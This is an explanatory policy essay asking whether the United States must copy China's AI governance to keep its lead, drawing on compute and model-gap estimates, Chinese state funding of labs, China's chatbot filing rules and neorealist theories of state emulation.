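# Does Racing with China on AI Require Matching Its Governance Model?

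## What does it mean to say the United States must match China's governance of AI?

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in artificial intelligence, and American officials and executives often describe the rivalry as a race. Some of them conclude that the United States cannot keep up with China's AI programme unless it adopts important parts of China's governance model, meaning the institutions, laws and habits by which a state owns, directs, funds, limits and uses its AI industry. People who make this argument, called the matching claim, can want quite different things. One may want Washington to take charge of the leading AI companies, while another may only want fewer rules for them, arguing that their Chinese competitors have fewer.

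Frontier laboratories are the companies and institutes that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run the models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, reports in its guide to AI hardware, *Topic Overview*, that the chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand for them exceeds supply.

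Export controls are legal limits on what firms may sell abroad. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022 and again in 2023. In testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) says the controls slowed Chinese laboratories in the near term but pushed Beijing into an all-out effort to make its own chips. Rhodium Group's study of the controls, *Recursive Self-Denial*, recounts that late in 2026 the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American compute in overseas data centres.

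### The gap in late 2026

In November 2026, Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American frontier laboratories led their Chinese counterparts by six to nine months and that the United States had roughly seven times as much compute as China.

The evidence supports the compute figure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, a ratio of just over seven to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, though the estimate ranges from 290,000 to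 1.6 million.

The gap in models is harder to pin down, because it depends on which models and which tests one counts. On its own index of general capabilities, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a low of four months and a high of 14. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found a smaller gap on December 3. The best open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run, was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an American model on public sale had first reached its score 93 days earlier. This method leaves out unreleased American models, which would widen the gap, and Chinese models that can't be downloaded, which might narrow it. The lag looks longer for hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the top open-weight model, also Chinese, about half a year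 behind.

So Wang's range is reasonable, with three months as a low estimate. But the China scholar Samm Sacks called the lead "narrow and fragile" in an Associated Press report, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026).

The American lead over China is even larger in spending than in chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, by Chan's figures, while Alibaba planned about $53 billion over three years. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

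China's strengths are in energy and in deploying AI. Wang notes in Freedom Frequency that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States. China also uses AI widely in factories, ports and hospitals, which Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, consider more valuable than having the best model. They cite a survey in which 72% of people in China said they trust AI, against 32% in the United States.

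### Two things "match" can mean

Matching a rival's governance model means adopting its way of running things, which is different from matching its capabilities. Electricity policy illustrates the difference. Chan wants the United States to build power for data centres faster, and proposes simpler permits, more staff and money to approve grid connections, and more transformers. These measures aim for a Chinese result through ordinary American law. A statute that let a planning ministry in Washington order the construction of power lines would copy the Chinese method, and it could still fail to produce the power.

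Slogans blur the difference between competing with China on AI and adopting its governance. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full page in *The Washington Post* to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of such appeals, opens with the advertisement. A reader could agree with that headline without wanting the United States to adopt any part of China's system of government.

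The matching claim is about governance, and people have applied it to five different things:

1. Central direction or ownership. The government decides what the frontier laboratories build, or owns them. The attraction is concentration: one objection that Parrack takes up is that China might pool its compute in a single effort when the United States could not.
2. Power to compel military service from firms. The armed forces could require an AI company to work for them, where today they mostly have to win it over with contracts. The usual comparison is military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology, firms and research available to its armed forces.
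3. Data collection on citizens. Weaker privacy protection would give developers more to train on. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting work in areas such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones, as Transformer reports.
4. Lightness of regulation. The state puts fewer limits on developers. When California considered a bill in 2024 to require safety tests of powerful models, a website that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".
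5. State capital. Public money goes into AI companies and their suppliers. China has a new national venture fund of $138 billion, and robotics is one of its main targets, according to Chan. Sam Altman of OpenAI was making the American case as early as 2017, when he told intelligence officials that his company needed billions from the government to keep pace with China. One official later decided it was a sales pitch, Transformer notes.

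These are not a single programme. Central direction would increase the government's role in the laboratories while light regulation would reduce it, so anyone who wants both has to explain how they fit together. Evidence for one is also not evidence for the others. Even if state money sped up chipmaking, that would be no reason to think that reading citizens' messages improves a model.

### The argument, premise by premise

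Supporters rarely set the matching claim out in full. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. Losing the AI race to China would be intolerable.
2. China's governance model gives its AI programme an advantage.
3. The United States cannot gain that advantage, or offset it, in any other way.
4. The parts of the model that produce the advantage would also work in a democracy.

Therefore the United States must adopt those parts.

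Many people hold the first premise. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Waller writes in *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate*, "We can afford no peer competitor in AI." American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* supports the premise on the grounds that economic and military power increasingly depend on AI.

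A more specific reason is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group describes the full version, in which models build their successors with no human help, as not yet possible but perhaps near. If the first country to get there gains a decisive lead, being a few months ahead could decide the race permanently, and almost any sacrifice to gain those months looks justified. If the effects come gradually, AI is more like electricity than like a nuclear weapon, and a country can tolerate coming second. Chan reports that Chinese policymakers take roughly the second view and want a general-purpose technology for industry and public services, rather than artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). That doesn't refute the first premise, since a country can win a race it did not mean to enter, but it does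 weaken the idea that the two countries are racing toward the same goal.

The obvious difficulty with the second premise is that the United States is ahead, and a leader has no clear reason to copy a follower. The best answer is that the lead may not last. In Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang describes a view he used to hold, that compute is China's one great constraint and that if China overcame it, it would have almost every other advantage, including electrical power, more researchers and a more coordinated effort to spread AI through the economy. On this view, the American lead depends on a Chinese chip shortage that will eventually end.

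China has stayed within months of the frontier on about a seventh of the compute, but this is weaker evidence that its system works than it seems. Chan attributes China's close pursuit to more efficient models, smuggled chips, compute rented abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Scarcity and ingenuity would explain most of these without any help from Beijing's institutions. Wang has changed his mind over the past year and now gives more weight to the widening compute gap, Beijing's own limits on buying Nvidia chips, and founders' fear of the state, which cracked down on Alibaba founder Jack Ma in 2020.

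The third premise is important and the easiest to overlook. A country can offset a rival's advantage with a strength of its own, as the United States now offsets China's lead in power stations with its own lead in chips. How long that lasts depends heavily on American export policy. Rhodium Group modelled two courses. If Washington strikes deals that give Chinese firms access to American compute, the gap in compute peaks at 7:1 in 2027 and shrinks to 5:1 or 3:1 by 2030. If it strictly enforces export controls, the 2027 gap doubles from 6:1 to 12:1. The gap after that depends on how fast China can expand its own chip production, and in 2030 it could be anywhere from 5:1 to 17:1. Neither course requires the United States to borrow a Chinese institution, and nor does the alternative proposed in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), in which democracies build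 up compute together.

A supporter of the third premise therefore has to show that such measures will eventually not be enough. Electricity is probably the best example. Chan cites an International Energy Agency estimate that American data centres will need more than twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024, and controls on chip exports will not increase the supply.

The fourth premise is that China's institutions can be transplanted to the United States. An institution that works in China may depend on conditions the United States lacks, such as courts that seldom stop the government or a press that cannot campaign against it. Klaassen and McDonald reject this premise, though they accept much of the second, since they credit central coordination with China's rapid deployment of AI.

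An example shows why the argument needs all four. Suppose Beijing can order a power line to a new data centre and have it running within a year, while an American developer waits five years. Suppose someone then proposes giving Washington the same authority.

- If coming second in AI would cost the United States some export earnings and little else, the proposal may be sensible but nothing compels it.
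- If the Chinese data centre stands half empty for want of chips, the quick power line has given China no advantage to keep up with.
- If Congress can shorten the permit process, or an ally with spare electricity can host the data centre, America gets its compute without the new authority.
- If landowners would fight the American order in court for five years, the copied law delivers nothing.

In each case one premise fails, so "must" no longer follows, even if the other three are true. It could still follow that a government may adopt a Chinese practice, perhaps because it is cheap or convenient, but that decision would need much less justification.

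### Adopting the system and borrowing tools

The claim that the United States must match China's governance of AI has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, the United States must adopt China's system, in which the state has authority over AI companies, steers their research and money, and can enlist them whenever it wants. In the weak version, it must borrow selected tools, perhaps a public investment fund or lighter regulation, but can leave the rest of American government as it is.

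The weak version is easier to believe because the fourth premise has to hold for only one tool. But the second premise becomes harder to establish. A defender must show that this tool produces the advantage by itself, when it may work in China only because the rest of the system supports it. The weak version can also become so modest that it is hardly a claim about China. Chan suggests that Washington give university researchers more compute and pay American laboratories to release open models. The second idea responds to a Chinese success, but neither involves governing as China does. If the proposer would still want a measure even if China did the opposite, the case for it does not depend on matching China.

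Hardly anyone in American politics defends the strong version under that name, and it comes up in the debate mostly as a warning. The weak version has had support inside the White House. David Sacks, then its chief adviser on AI, defended the repeal of President Biden's AI order in 2025 by complaining that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", as quoted in Transformer. Klaassen and McDonald, by contrast, urge Western governments not to copy China's model.

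## How does China govern its AI programme?

China's party-state, meaning the government and the Chinese Communist Party treated as one governing structure, writes national plans, builds power lines for data centres, vets chatbots before launch and can ruin a founder who defies it. But private companies train most of the leading models and largely choose what to build. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls this arrangement state steering, in which Beijing shapes private firms through plans, funds, procurement, licences and guidance without owning them. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, quotes the official slogan for it, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." Many people who urge or fear copying China picture a chain of command running from Beijing down to the laboratories, which is about half right.

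### Plans in Beijing, rivalry in the provinces

China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 but gave few specifics. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an American Affairs study of Chinese industrial policy, shows that later plans are more concrete. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued AI Plus, a plan for spreading AI through six areas, including science, industry and government. It targets 70% "deep integration" by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, mentions AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as the previous plan.

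None of these plans commits China to one technical approach. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu want to reach artificial general intelligence by scaling language models. Other researchers expect more from robots and cars that learn by acting in the physical world. Policymakers lean towards the general-purpose view of AI, but American Affairs concludes that Beijing has not settled on one approach and is supporting work on all of them.

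Provincial and city officials compete to turn the plans into projects. They win promotion by delivering visible results in sectors that Beijing has named, and Beijing has named AI, so nearly all of them want an AI industry. Many cities now issue compute vouchers, which typically pay 30 to 60% of a company's bill for rented computing. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, has offered up to $1.1 million. Hangzhou also pays developers 1 million yuan for making a model open source, and 5 million yuan for a product with uses in heavy industry. Lin (2026) points out in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that Anhui province's AI plan gives competition with other regions as its reason for investing.

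This rivalry spreads policies fast, but it also produces a lot of duplication. In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained that officials everywhere were backing AI, computing power and electric cars. American Affairs quotes him asking, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" His complaint suggests that China does not have a real command system, in which the central government would decide what each province develops.

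Central planning is most visible in where China puts its data centres. In 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which sends computing work from the crowded coast to eight hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap land and power. Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province with plenty of hydropower, is now one of the main sites. In one of its development zones, the local power bureau built five substations and 130 dedicated lines for a cluster of data centres. A comparable American project can wait up to a decade for permits and a grid connection.

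The state also shapes the market as a customer. The new Five-Year Plan provides for government purchases of computing services, and the agency that supervises the largest state-owned companies has pressed them to invest in compute, according to the Cairo Review. Yu reports that state-linked data centres face purchasing mandates and informal guidance to replace Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones, which guarantees Huawei and its Chinese competitors a minimum level of demand.

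### State money in private laboratories

State investment in AI companies has grown quickly. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook data cited in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026). The most important fund for the laboratories is the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which has 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) and answers to the finance and industry ministries. Provinces that want a share of central money usually have to contribute their own. The $138 billion venture fund that Chan described to Congress is separate and much broader.

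DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. Until then it was funded by High-Flyer, a hedge fund also started by its founder, Liang Wenfeng (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). In May, Lazarus reported that the state's chip fund (the Big Fund) was leading DeepSeek's first outside round. But when the round closed in June at about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), the largest backer was Liang, who put in 20 billion yuan. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, treats the deal as a victory for the founder's control.

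The state invested in DeepSeek on unusual terms. Commercial investors such as Tencent accepted a five-year ban on selling and no voting rights, while the National AI Industry Investment Fund got votes and could sell at any time, according to Fortune (2026). TrendForce (2026) puts the fund's contribution at 1 billion yuan. Both relied on the same report by the news site The Information, which Reuters could not immediately verify. Company filings support at least the size of the stake. *Built and Owned* (2026), by the ownership-data firm WireScreen, traced the shareholders of five leading laboratories and found a 0.28% state holding in DeepSeek, about what 1 billion yuan would have bought at the reported valuation.

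More state money followed in DeepSeek's second round. In November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* listed the backers from official registration records. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, and a unit of Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7% of the money in a partnership that now owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, giving each roughly 1.3% of the company. Tencent and the battery maker CATL put in more.

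The state's stake in Moonshot is larger. Cheng (2026), writing in the state-run newspaper *China Daily*, reported in May that a Beijing city AI fund, a Shanghai state fund and China Mobile had become shareholders. Yicai Global (2026) also named the Beijing fund and China Mobile. In July the national AI fund anchored a further $3.5 billion round, according to Park at the news site Forkast, who cites Bloomberg. WireScreen traced each shareholder to its ultimate owners and found that 18 government bodies together held 18.1% of Moonshot's Chinese company, though none of them is listed as a direct shareholder. The largest holder, with 7.4%, is the national pension fund, which the state is unlikely to use to direct research.

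| Laboratory | Founders' position | State holding, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% of the Chinese company | 0.28%, reportedly with votes |
| Moonshot | 51.8% of the Chinese company | 18.1%, through funds and partnerships |
| MiniMax | 72.1% of votes when it listed in January | No figure |
| Zhipu | 30.2%, held by eight allied shareholders | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
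| StepFun | Awaiting new filings | Shanghai state investors joined in January; share unknown |

WireScreen's figures show who owns these companies, but the state can also exert control without owning shares. Lazarus reports that in April 2026 the planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, not to accept American capital without its permission.

### The Party and the duty to assist

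The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party unit in any organisation with three or more Party members, and China's Company Law requires firms to accommodate one. The Party committee decides major questions in a state-owned company, but in a private company it has the narrower formal role of checking that the firm obeys the law and leading the staff union. The informal influence of Party units in AI laboratories is difficult to observe. WireScreen notes that only seven of 52 people who led Chinese AI in early 2025 were Party members, and almost all of those seven were officials or laboratory directors.

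A small shareholding can give the state a more direct say in a company. In 2021 a fund partly controlled by China's internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. People in the industry call such stakes "golden shares". The reported terms of the national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek look similar, although the known privilege in that case is a vote rather than a board seat.

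The law also requires companies to help the security services. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical assistance to the police and state security. A company that objected could not count on an independent court to protect it. These powers are much better documented than their use on the AI laboratories, and according to the Cairo Review, there is no evidence that the laboratories are deeply involved in military work.

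With this much leverage, Beijing has little reason to seize a laboratory. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to first try tighter licensing, control over who gets compute, and direct instructions, and to keep formal nationalisation for emergencies, such as a war over Taiwan, a disastrous accident, or an indispensable company that refused to cooperate.

### What a developer must do before launch

China regulates AI services that the public can use. The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other agencies brought into force in August 2023. They exempt research, and models that a company uses only internally. A technical document of February 2024 spelled out the safety tests, and a national standard along the same lines replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, a developer with a new chatbot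 goes through these steps:

1. It checks the training data. It samples each source and rejects any in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. Staff then inspect at least 4,000 items from the whole collection, and 96% must pass.
2. It tests the answers. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and needs acceptable answers to 90%. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", the Party's official list of national virtues. In practice this means material that attacks the political system, encourages separatism or damages the country's image. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights.
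3. It tests the refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones, many of them about Chinese politics, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject.
4. It files the model. The developer sends its safety assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the regulator, which can test the model itself before passing the file to Beijing. A company that only builds an app on somebody else's approved model has a shorter registration with the local office.
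5. It labels the output. Since September 2025, services have had to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a visible or audible notice, and to put a hidden label in the file's metadata.

The regulator calls step four a filing, but it works much like a licence because a public chatbot cannot lawfully launch until the filing is complete. The requirement has not kept many products off the market, and the regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

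According to American Affairs, China actively regulates software and removes obstacles to physical construction, while the United States leaves software mostly unregulated and delays construction with permit requirements.

### Private companies in fierce competition

Lin argues that market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as state direction has. The country has about 5,100 AI firms, and Chinese commentators describe their rivalry as *neijuan*, or involution, a competition so intense that it exhausts everyone in it. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its best model by 75%. The companies also hire researchers away from one another with offers worth millions. DeepSeek reportedly raised money partly to keep its staff, since competitors could offer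 stock options that it could not.

The same companies also own stakes in one another. Tencent has invested in all five labs WireScreen examined and Alibaba in three, although both train their own frontier models. A planner probably would not design an industry in which the largest firms finance their competitors.

Lin's evidence clearly shows that the state does not run this market. It gives weaker support to his claim that the market matters as much as the state, because he also says Beijing's policies helped shape each kind of rivalry. Price wars, for example, last longer when city governments pay part of companies' computing costs.

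Chinese laboratories seem to release open-weight models mostly for commercial reasons. A laboratory short of compute can win developers around the world by giving them a model to run on their own machines. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hangzhou's reward of 1 million yuan is far too small to explain the releases, given what a leading model costs to train.

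The leaders of these companies also owe less to state direction than the plans might suggest. Sixteen of the 52 leaders on WireScreen's list had worked for Microsoft, most of them at the research laboratory it opened in Beijing in 1998. Private companies have been building technology for the Chinese state for even longer. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) describes how China's first private computer company, founded in 1984, overtook state-led efforts to write software for Chinese characters and then grew by selling to ministries and state-owned firms.

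### Which parts help and which parts hurt

Electricity is the clearest case of state planning helping China's AI programme. Yu puts China's energy capacity at twice that of the United States and describes how planners place wind farms, solar farms and nuclear plants together with data centres. The effect is easy to trace, because a data centre can open once the power bureau builds the lines. But American Affairs estimates that all the AI compute in Guizhou equals only about 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of what Elon Musk's company xAI has at one site in Memphis. China has added power capacity faster than it can get chips, so most of the benefit is still to come.

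The push for diffusion probably helps as well. The industry ministry and its partners want 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects in factories by 2027, and a manager who knows that the government favours AI takes less risk in buying it. The size of the effect is uncertain, because officials who win promotion by hitting a target have a reason to inflate the count, and China's existing robotics suppliers would have made its factories a good market for AI without any plan.

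The case that patient capital, meaning money that can wait many years for a return, explains China's progress is weaker for AI models than for semiconductors. DeepSeek was funded by a hedge fund when it drew worldwide attention in January 2025, and the state bought a share more than a year later. None of the five laboratories in WireScreen's study began as a state company. The study found that state capital tends to arrive later, which suggests that the state invests in laboratories that have already succeeded more than it creates them. Chip factories, by contrast, take years to pay off, if they ever do, and Beijing has financed chipmakers through long periods when a private investor might have given up.

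The crackdown that began in 2020 is probably the most damaging thing the state has done to its technology industry. That October, Alibaba's Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted what would have been the largest stock-market listing in history at the time, that of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). That July they opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its shares began trading in New York, and then banned companies from making a profit on tutoring in school subjects.

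Investment in Chinese AI later fell by more than half, from $23.3 billion in 2021 to between $10 billion and $11 billion a year since 2024, according to the PitchBook figures. It is hard to tell how much of the fall the crackdown caused, because investment peaked after it had begun, venture funding also slumped around the world in 2022, and Washington has barred Americans from backing Chinese AI companies since January 2025. Beijing's attempts to repair the damage are better evidence that the crackdown did harm. A law passed in 2025 promises support for private business, and the Cairo Review interprets the current emphasis on pay, talent and private firms as a sign that officials know how much they depend on people they could drive away. It calls the continuing danger over-steering, in which controls accumulate until they stifle experimentation.

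Pressure to buy Chinese chips hurts China's AI laboratories now but may help the country later. The city of Beijing refunds 40% of the cost of computing on domestic chips and only 30% on foreign ones. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, with official encouragement, had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips but returned to Nvidia's after persistent technical failures. But guaranteed customers give Huawei money and experience. Chan notes that Chinese chips took 41% of the domestic market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90% before 2023. American export controls contributed to this shift by removing Nvidia's best products from the market.

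Censorship burdens Chinese AI developers in ways that test scores barely measure. A model can refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings and still write excellent code, and Chinese models have stayed too close to the frontier for censorship to have reduced their general ability very much. The filing process takes staff and time, which a small company can spare less easily than Alibaba can. Test scores also leave out any products that founders decided were too risky to build.

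The effects of most of these policies are difficult to prove because so much changed at once. Beijing began its national computing network in 2022, the same year Washington restricted chip sales, and both changed what Chinese companies did. Comparing cities does not isolate the effect of local support either. Hangzhou, for example, supports companies generously but already had Alibaba. A defender of the Chinese model could plausibly argue that its greatest contribution came much earlier, through decades of spending on schools, universities and the electricity grid, which supplied the engineers and power that private laboratories now use. But a democracy can pay for all of those without adopting China's system of government.

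## Why might competition make rival states alike?

The matching claim draws on the old idea that rival states grow alike because a state that ignores a better method falls behind one that adopts it. The best-known version is in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), where the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote that "competition produces a tendency toward the sameness of the competitors". The book founded neorealism, a school that explains what states do mainly by the fact that no government stands above them. Nobody has to rescue a state in trouble, so each must look after itself and watch what the others do.

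Waltz's example was Prussia, which defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Japan and the main continental powers soon copied its general staff, a permanent body of officers who plan wars in peacetime. Britain and the United States did not, and Waltz's explanation was that they were outside the immediate arena of competition.

### Selection and emulation

Competition could make rival states alike through selection or emulation. Selection eliminates states that compete poorly, much as bankruptcy eliminates companies that use expensive methods, and the survivors look alike even if none of them studied another. Emulation occurs when a government sees a practice succeed elsewhere and deliberately copies it.

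Selection can spread a practice without anyone understanding why it works, but only if the losers disappear, and Waltz observed that states die far less often than firms. Competition must therefore make modern states alike mainly through emulation, which depends on officials judging correctly what made their rival strong. In AI, selection would matter only on the most pessimistic reading of the matching claim's first premise, in which the losing country ceases to govern itself.

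### How war shaped governments

The German historian Otto Hintze had already connected military competition with forms of government. He held that the state began as a military organisation, and that army and state were at first almost the same thing. But he did not expect war to give every country the same constitution. In a 1906 lecture, *Staatsverfassung und Heeresverfassung* (roughly, the constitution of the state and of the army), he contrasted England with the continental powers, which needed large standing armies and built bureaucratic monarchies to support them. England could rely on the sea and its navy. A navy is hard to use against a country's own population, and England kept its Parliament.

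Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, explains how waging war leads to building states. A ruler who wants to defeat a neighbour needs soldiers, and paying them requires taxes. Taxes require assessors, collectors and courts, which remain after the war ends. Labaree (2021), in *The State as Organized Crime*, stresses that the rulers of early modern Europe wanted to win wars and built states without setting out to do so.

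This is the best historical support for the matching claim, because it explains how foreign rivalry changes domestic government. But the amount of change varied. In Tilly's comparison, Prussia had few resources and needed an enormous bureaucracy to raise an army on the scale of its larger neighbours', while England had a rich commercial economy to tax and managed with a smaller central apparatus.

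Resende-Santos (2007) combined Waltz's theory with Tilly's history in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army*, a book about why Argentina, Brazil and Chile rebuilt their armies on the German pattern. *From Offsetting to Emulation* (Dall'Agnol, 2022), an article on Russian military reform, sets out the book's three ways for a state to strengthen itself against a threat. The state can innovate, by inventing a new way to organise and fight; emulate, by systematically copying another country's technology, organisation and doctrine; or offset, which Resende-Santos uses narrowly to mean adding troops, weapons and money to what the state already has. States that emulate choose their model by "proven effectiveness", meaning victory in a major war.

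The South American cases mostly fit this. Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), which reprints part of a review of the book, recounts that the three countries had admired the French army until Prussia beat it. Chile adopted the Prussian model first because it feared a war with Argentina. Argentina followed, and Brazil was the slowest. All three were mainly afraid of one another, and their earlier victories had made this worse, because taking territory had made their neighbours hostile.

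Argentina's timing fits less well. It kept its old army for about a decade after Chile began copying Germany, although it was one of the richest countries in the world and its economy was growing by some 5% a year. In the chapter *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930*, Resende-Santos says the delay had causes other than money. In 1896 the war minister, Guillermo Villanueva, warned, "It is no longer possible to improvise armies as in the past." Yet the delay did Argentina no lasting harm, and by 1914 it was the continent's main military power. A country would still worry about a similar delay in AI if it expected whoever first built self-improving AI to win permanently.

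### Two states and one decision

A simple game shows what the theory assumes. Two rival states each have an AI programme, and each must either keep its present institutions or centralise by putting the programme under state direction. A higher payoff means that a state does better overall.

| What the two states do | If centralising gives an advantage | If centralising slows the programme |
|---|---|---|
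| Both keep their institutions | 3 each | 3 each |
| One centralises alone | 4 for it, 1 for its rival | 2 for it, 4 for its rival |
| Both centralise | 2 each | 1 each |

Suppose that centralising gives an advantage. Against a rival that keeps its institutions, a state scores 4 by centralising and 3 by keeping its own. Against a rival that centralises, it scores 2 by centralising and 1 by keeping its own. Centralising is the dominant strategy because it is better whatever the rival does. Both states therefore centralise and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept their institutions. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The matching claim has the same structure, since neither state likes the result but each would do worse if it alone held back.

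Now suppose that centralising slows the programme, perhaps because officials pick worse projects than companies would. Against a rival that keeps its institutions, a state scores 3 by keeping its own and 2 by centralising. Against a rival that centralises, it scores 4 by keeping its institutions and 1 by centralising. Each state now does better by keeping its institutions whatever its rival does, so both stay at 3.

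The states are equally fierce rivals in both cases. Only the assumed effect of centralising differs, and that difference reverses the answer. Rivalry alone therefore doesn't force a state to centralise. The argument that the United States must centralise because it is in a race leaves out the matching claim's second premise, that China's model gives its programme an advantage, and the conclusion depends on that premise.

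China already steers its AI companies to some extent, so the most important comparisons for Washington are those against a centralised rival. Copying China raises the American score from 1 to 2 if centralising helps, but if it hurts, copying cuts the score from 4 to 1 and the United States loses the lead that China's mistake had given it.

Real countries may also face different payoffs. Central direction might speed up a programme in a country with experienced planners but slow it down in one without them. One state would then centralise while the other did not, and competition would keep them different. The scores also have to cover everything a state cares about, so the 4 for a lone centraliser assumes that its victory is still worth having.

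### Other answers to a strong rival

States have often responded to a dangerous rival without copying it. Dall'Agnol, following Resende-Santos, describes offsetting as the most common response. In the 1990s, for example, Russia relied on its nuclear weapons to offset its weak conventional forces and postponed large-scale army reform. American spending on compute is also a form of offsetting.

Horowitz's dissertation notes that a state can also respond to a military innovation by countering it, finding allies or moving towards neutrality. The clearest example in his later book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, is the aircraft carrier. After the Second World War, most countries facing American carriers preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles to carriers of their own. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons chose American protection instead, and accepted the obligations of an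 alliance.

Realists can reply that great powers behave differently from other states. Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, conclude that over the past two centuries great powers typically avoided balancing against one another through alliances but consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances. This weakens the carrier example, because most countries could never have afforded a carrier fleet, and the United States and China are both great powers.

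But the reply supports the matching claim less than it seems to, because in Waltz's theory states copy the most successful competitor, and at the frontier of AI that is the United States. The theory therefore predicts that China would copy America, as Chinese laboratories already do when they train models on the outputs of American ones. If Washington copied Beijing, the leader would be copying the runner-up, whose system has not yet shown anything like the "proven effectiveness" of the Prussian army in 1871.

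A realist might answer that leading states that wait for proof get overtaken. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made every older battleship out of date, including its own. Horowitz describes how Germany and other new naval powers, which had been inferior to Britain but had no large old fleet to replace, then gained on it. If a Chinese institution had a similar effect on AI, a state that delayed adopting it would fall behind. But sailors could see that the *Dreadnought* outclassed earlier ships, whereas people dispute whether state direction is superior to private laboratories.

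### Copying the wrong thing

A government that has decided to copy its rival still has to work out which features caused the rival's success, and the history of the mass army shows how hard that can be. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, a study of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, attributes the growth of armies to the railways, which made it possible to move and supply far larger forces. Many accounts start instead with the French Revolution, when France called on the whole nation to fight, but the study found little evidence that the Revolution was a turning point in how many people states mobilised. On that finding, granting subjects French-style citizenship would have been the wrong way for a king to get a bigger army.

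Chile may have copied only the surface features of the Prussian system. Sater and Herwig argue in *The Grand Illusion* that its army adopted only the most superficial aspects of the German military ethos. Emil Körner, a German officer, led much of the reform. The encyclopedia entry *Körner, Emil (1846–1920)* likewise describes the army he left behind in 1910 as a copy of the Kaiser's on the surface.

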